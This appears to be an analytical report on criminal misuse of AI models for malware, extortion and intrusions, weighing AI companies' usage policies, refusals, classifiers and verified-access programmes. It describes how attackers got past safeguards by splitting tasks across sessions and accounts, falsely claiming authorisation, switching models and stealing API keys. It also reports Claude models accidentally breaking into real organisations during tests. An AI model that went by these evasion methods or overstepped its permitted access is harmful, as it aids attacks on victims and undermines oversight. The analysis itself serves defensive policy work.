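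Guru and colleagues' survey at Anthropic seems to suggest otherwise, since about two thirds of the banned accounts had used Claude to develop malware. The researchers started with people who were misusing AI and could seldom tell whether those people went on to attack anyone, while Sophos started with attacks and rarely knew whether AI had been used. Neither source gives the share of all attacks that involve AI.

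### Careless criminals and confident agents

Much of the outside evidence exists because criminals failed to protect their own servers. The four groups CrowdStrike described all left their AI systems open to anyone who found them, as did Aur0ra's operator, the attacker who exploited PaperCut, and The Gentlemen's affiliate. A more careful criminal who used AI in the same way would probably not appear in any of these reports, so the criminals who were exposed may not be typical in skill.

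Investigators who find a server still have to decide how much of its contents to believe. In September 2026 Gambit reported that a criminal was using three AI systems to attack online retailers at a cost of about $25 per company. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) separates three kinds of evidence: stolen data and tools on the server, damage that Gambit could confirm on victims' websites, and the AI's own logs and claims. The harm Gambit accounts for includes at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies and code for stealing card details on five companies' websites. A total based on the agents' logs alone would be much less trustworthy, as the evasion laboratory's results show.

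Outsiders can also check more of what these firms publish. CloudSEK published digital fingerprints of Aur0ra's encryptor, which let other researchers recognise a copy, and Sysdig reproduced much of JADEPUFFER's code. Anthropic has a fair reason not to distribute GTG-5004's ransomware, but it could have reported how the samples performed against common security products.

AI companies have better records than anyone of what happens on their own services, but those records reveal a problem only if the companies check them. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, describes a handful of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in which Claude reached the internet by mistake and broke into real organisations. This happened as early as April 2026, but Anthropic found out only when it audited 141,006 tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar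 accident. "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is," said Gregory Allen, a former US defence official. Allen was talking about the companies' accidents, but criminals have more reason to hide what they do.

Criminals can also make the records harder to connect. Aur0ra's operators reached Claude through Cursor, and the Chinese-speaking attacker described by CrowdStrike used a Chinese proxy service. Anthropic may have seen their requests without knowing who sent them. Aur0ra's operators also used models from xAI and Moonshot, so even a complete record at Anthropic would cover only part of their work.

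Everyone who publishes these accounts has something to sell. A frightening case makes an AI company's model look powerful and may support its case for particular regulations, while a reassuring one helps it avoid blame for harm to victims. Security firms can also profit from either alarm or reassurance. Sophos concludes that existing defences still work against attackers who use AI, and it sells those defences. That is no reason to reject Sophos' count, because the company explains how it counted and what it left out. A bare statement that a tool is "capable", or that a model provided nothing new, deserves less trust because readers can't see what would have led the company to say otherwise.

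### When an investigator and a company disagree

Outside investigators and AI companies have occasionally described the same attack. In early 2026 Gambit reported that hackers had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. When they ran into problems with Claude, they turned to ChatGPT to analyse data and learn which credentials would let them move through the systems unnoticed. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it had found other attempts by the same hackers to break its rules, and that its models had "refused to comply with these attempts".

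Both accounts could be true. ChatGPT may have refused openly malicious requests and answered others that looked like ordinary data analysis or system administration. OpenAI's statement covers only requests it recognised as breaking its rules, while Gambit described what the hackers got from the model. A company that counts refusals can report that its safeguards worked even when its model helped the attackers.

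Anthropic did not answer the newspaper's questions, but it had told Bloomberg that it had investigated and disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. That statement confirms some misuse but doesn't show how much of the theft depended on Claude. Neither company's reply included any of the conversations.

### Nothing new, yet dependent on AI

OpenAI and Anthropic apply different tests of uplift. OpenAI has repeatedly found no novel capabilities, while Anthropic found that GTG-5004 depended on Claude. These findings are compatible, because someone can depend completely on a model for something that thousands of other people already know how to do.

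The outside investigators mostly support OpenAI on novelty. Sophos, Bitdefender, Sysdig and CrowdStrike all reported familiar techniques in attacks they had chosen to publish partly because AI was involved. If models were regularly giving criminals new methods, those methods would be likely to appear in these reports.

Outside evidence also supports the companies' accounts of criminals who depend on AI. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a young man from Ethiopia who took over other people's servers and ran Claude on them. The owner of one server contacted OALABS, a research group, which led to the exposure of his full prompt history. His instructions were vague and full of mistakes, and Claude wrote all the code. He got into data belonging to at least 14 companies, and tried but failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency.

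An expert might also give a capable agent short, careless instructions, so vague prompts don't prove the user lacked expertise. But a full prompt history is much better evidence than the forum adverts Anthropic published for GTG-5004, and it comes from researchers who don't sell the model.

Cisco Talos used prompt logs from criminals' own machines to compare people of different abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that a criminal's existing skill largely determined what they got from AI. Novices built working projects but lacked the expertise to improve them, while skilled operators built platforms that Talos called "astonishing". Still, one inexperienced operator gained control of nearly 2,000 Android televisions to flood websites with traffic.

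The novice in that case depended on the model and got something limited but harmful, while the experts depended on it less and gained more. A company that has mostly caught novices is therefore more likely to report that criminals depend on AI than one that has mostly caught experts.

OpenAI's test looks only for new capabilities, so it misses more when the model runs the attack. The attacker from Indonesia could have found every technique in a manual, but would still have needed the skill and time to carry out the attacks. An agent supplies some of both.

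None of these investigations had a comparison group, so their estimates of uplift are judgements. Sela could not watch Aur0ra's operators repeat the same intrusions without Cursor, and Sophos could not run the evasion laboratory again without agents. Raz and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with PromptLock, but it compared two models and had no human participants.

A trial that measured uplift directly would randomly divide people with similar skills into two groups, one with a model and the other with only a search engine. Both would attempt the same task on machines set up for the purpose. The model's contribution would be the difference in how many people finished and how quickly. To test the apparent conflict between OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers would need novices and experts in both groups, since Talos' findings suggest that an average over everyone would hide the difference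 between them. They would also need to check that the finished program worked, rather than rely on statements from the participant or the model.

Such a trial would still miss part of the problem, because volunteers might have only an afternoon, while GTG-5004 had months and could return to Claude after every failure. The group without a model should also be allowed to download a leaked builder, as criminals do. If the fair alternative to a chatbot for Dale is LockBit's builder, a trial that allows only a search engine and a programming manual will overstate how much the chatbot helped him.

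## Would a rule that allows demonstrations but refuses weaponization have stopped these actors?

When a company learns of a flaw in its software, its defenders often need a proof of concept, code that exploits the flaw on a test machine, because that is the most convincing way to show whether an attacker could use it. They don't need a program that deletes the company's backups. This suggests a rule that AI models may help people show that an attack works, but should refuse to add features whose main use is to harm victims, such as hiding from security software, preventing recovery or demanding money.

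### What the policies prohibit

None of the three companies' usage policies distinguishes demonstrations from weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed wording. Users must not create or distribute "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code", and without authorisation they must not bypass endpoint protection or look for and exploit vulnerabilities. An exemption covers lawful security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. The policy depends more on permission than on how finished the code is. A tester may write an evasion feature with a client's consent, but may not even look for vulnerabilities in the client's systems without it. Anthropic bans extortion in a separate list of fraudulent practices, which has no exemption for research.

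This wording is fairly new. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) mentioned malware only as a fraudulent practice, alongside scams and phishing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a section on attacks against computers and networks, citing malware creation as one of the risks. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* gives the section's heading as "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". The current heading adds "Without Authorization". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured the latest revision on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. GTG-5004's ransomware kit already broke the 2024 rules, so Anthropic's problem in that case was enforcement.

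OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), also revised in October, prohibit "malicious or abusive cyber activity" but don't mention malware, evasion or exploits by name. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits users from facilitating "Spam, phishing, or malware". Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Broad wording lets a company act against almost any abuse, but a security researcher can't tell from it whether the model will write a proof of concept.

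### What the safeguards block

The automated classifiers that block requests follow more specific rules. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. It prohibits ransomware, evasion, and any help with writing, improving or debugging malware. It calls exploit development "high-risk dual use" because professionals do it every day, but blocks that too until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Fable may look for flaws that other widely available models could find, fix known flaws, and take malware apart to see how it works. These safeguards are stricter than the proposed rule because they also block many demonstrations.

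OpenAI comes closest to the rule, but only for people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares its models' answers to a request for a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a check for affected versions. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but refuses to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, will also run it against a live target. For verified defenders, OpenAI still blocks stealth, stealing login details, and deploying malware.

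### Requests with no good explanation

The rule works best when a request has hardly any innocent use. GTG-5004's ransomware deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps. An administrator who is short of disk space might delete old copies, but wouldn't need a program that then encrypts everything else. GTG-2002's ransom notes cited the victims' finances and threatened them with trouble from regulators. A trainer might want a sample note for a staff exercise, but not one based on a real organisation's stolen financial records. A model could refuse both requests without inconveniencing many honest users.

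Refusal would have hindered GTG-5004 more than GTG-2002. GTG-2002 could have written a cruder ransom note by hand and still threatened the victims, because it had their files. If Anthropic is right about GTG-5004's skills, the seller could not have added the evasion features alone, and an encryptor without them would have been hard to sell for $400.

Novices also have to reveal more than experts, who can ask about one function and keep the rest private. Dale can't put separate components together himself, so he has to give the model the whole program, and he has to paste it back in when his ransomware crashes. This gives a classifier plenty to recognise.

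The published cases probably understate how many people a refusal stops, because someone who gives up after the first refusal rarely becomes a case study. Google did mention one group that abandoned its session when Gemini refused. An open request for ransomware also gives the AI provider a reason to look at the rest of the account.

### The gray zone

OpenAI's October 2025 report comes close to testing the rule. ChatGPT refused the Russian-speaking developer's openly malicious requests, but the developer still got useful components. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that "could, depending on their context, indicate either innocuous activities or abuse", such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website.

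The same report describes a group of accounts whose Korean-speaking users may have been working for North Korea. Each account seemed to be used for one narrow job, such as converting a Chrome browser extension for Safari or setting up a private network connection on a Windows server. Some other requests were more suspicious, such as those about extracting passwords saved in a browser. But OpenAI put many of the requests in the gray zone, since legitimate developers also debug software, write browser extensions and work with encryption.

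Chinese-speaking hackers, apparently serving their government's intelligence needs, asked ChatGPT for small changes to their tools, such as renaming functions and hiding readable text. Either change can stop a detection signature from matching. But programmers rename functions all the time, and a model that refused to do it would be of little use to them. ScopeCreep's developer mostly needed ordinary bug fixes, which look even less like weaponization.

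A company can learn more about a user by judging that user's requests together. Suppose a million people ask for code that reads a browser's saved cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, and 1,000 of them are thieves. Refusing everyone would turn away 999 honest users for each thief. Now suppose that half the thieves also ask for code that replaces copied text and code that pads a program with useless instructions, while only one honest user in 10,000 asks for all three. If the company investigates everyone who made all three requests, it will look at about 600 people, 500 of them thieves, and miss the other 500 thieves. Requests are also harder to connect when someone opens a new account for each one, as ScopeCreep's developer did.

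### When the demonstration is the weapon

The rule is weakest for exploits, because some demonstration exploits can be used in an attack with little or no further work. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used Claude to develop a WordPress exploit in a test setup, as an honest researcher might, and then used it on victims' websites. A model following the rule could have helped until the actor aimed the exploit at someone else's site.

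The PaperCut attacker needed many rounds of corrections after the laboratory demonstration. Those corrections might count as weaponization under the rule, but a penetration tester with several clients also has to make an exploit work on differently configured servers.

The rule also doesn't fit attacks that a model runs itself. A command that lists the shared folders on a network is neither a proof of concept nor a weapon, and whether it is part of a crime depends on whose network it is. Anthropic's test of permission suits these cases better. But some criminals have falsely claimed to be authorised testers, and a model can't reliably check that claim from the conversation alone.

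The table estimates what the rule would have done if a model had applied it to each request separately.

| Actor | Refused | Probably allowed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-5004 | Evasion, deleting backups | Encryption routines, error handling | Large, if the seller depended on Claude |
| GTG-2002 | Ransom notes, disguising a tool | Sorting files, many network commands | Some delay |
| Russian-speaking developer (OpenAI, October 2025) | Openly malicious code | Many separate components | Small, since ChatGPT did refuse and the work continued |
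| ScopeCreep | Antivirus exclusions | Most repairs | Small |
| GTG-50029 (hacktivist) | Use on victims' sites | Writing and testing the exploit | Small |
| GTG-20006 (Russian state link) | Rebuilding malware until nothing detects it | Routine server administration | Slower rebuilding by the group's own programmers |

### What refusal costs defenders

Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems, need evasion too. A bank that pays for EDR wants to know whether a quiet intruder could get past it, and a tester who sets off every alarm can't find out. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion, but blocks it on Fable because it groups evasion with activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

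Anthropic also blocks many requests it considers low-risk, as a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable than for earlier models so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had trouble with earlier GPT models refusing questions that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI has warned that its monitoring may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts the system.

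When one model refuses, criminals can try another. Aur0ra's operators used models from xAI and Moonshot as well as Claude, and the Chinese-speaking hackers in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) predicts that models with advanced hacking abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide. If only one company enforces the rule, its honest customers bear the full inconvenience, while criminals can get the refused help elsewhere.

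Some evidence suggests that strict blocking works. In the cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The actors all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may have kept criminals off the stronger models, but criminals may also have preferred cheaper ones. Either way, these actors could still get a good deal of help from Claude.

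A refusal also helps only if users can't easily get around it. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, as an example. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell would have been serious before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

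By that standard, a jailbreak that let Dale write ordinary ransomware might get a low score, since he could download LockBit's builder instead. Yet the proposed rule is largely meant to prevent this kind of help. The scale is a reasonable guide to which jailbreaks a company should fix first, but a jailbreak with a low score can still lead to people getting hurt.

### Watching accounts as well as requests

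The companies use other safeguards besides refusals. To deal with the gray zone, OpenAI looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". After a conversation, it also compares suspicious activity with outside intelligence about known attackers. This can expose a project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts, though by then the person may already have the code. A support page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review.

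After discovering GTG-2002, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity and added another detection method to its routine enforcement. After GTG-5004, it introduced checks for people who upload, modify or generate malware. Upload checks seem better suited to catching novices than developers who show the model only a few lines of code.

All three companies can close accounts. OpenAI also describes milder measures, such as lowering a user's limits, asking them to sign in again or moving them to a more restricted level of access. These let a company act when its suspicion is too weak to justify a ban.

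A ban is less useful when the account belongs to someone else. According to Anthropic, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a victim. Closing such an account stops the attacker for a while, but it also cuts off the company whose key they stole.

OpenAI and Anthropic also share indicators, technical traces such as a server's address that help others recognise the same actor. Public reports can help in the same way. After Anthropic exposed a propaganda operation, OpenAI linked it to an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI had disrupted. That case did not involve malware, but investigators face the same problem when criminals split their work between models. OpenAI wants AI companies to share such information faster, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

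### Checking who is asking

OpenAI and Anthropic now give verified professionals access to models that refuse less, to reduce the burden on honest testers. In April 2026 OpenAI began expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users get broader access as OpenAI learns more about who they are and what they need it for.

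Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with government-issued photo identification, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing, exploit development and offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. They must also confirm that they carry out background checks.
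- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Under an earlier version of the programme, applicants had no ordinary way to request help with ransomware code, which Anthropic described as almost always malicious. The current list of activities barred at every level includes extortion and the mass destruction of data, but it doesn't mention ransomware code or evasion. The usage policy still applies in full, including its ban on malware and its exemption for authorised research. A professional red team, which imitates real attackers, may therefore get help that Anthropic would refuse an anonymous customer. The programme answers the objection that testers need evasion, and does so better than any rule about features could.

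Red Team Access doesn't help every honest tester. Independent researchers can't apply, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. In October 2026 Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review applications because of high demand.

Verified accounts are also worth stealing, because they get fewer refusals. Both companies require stronger login security for their more permissive access. Anthropic also requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a thief like the one who used a stolen key for three weeks would have to steal a new one each week.

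Identity checks can't establish that someone is honest. Defense Access is open to people who earn rewards for reporting flaws, so the extortionist who claimed such rewards from two victims might have qualified. But Anthropic would then have had a name and photo ID for the account. It also requires most Defense Access users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which would have given investigators a record of what the attacker did with Claude.
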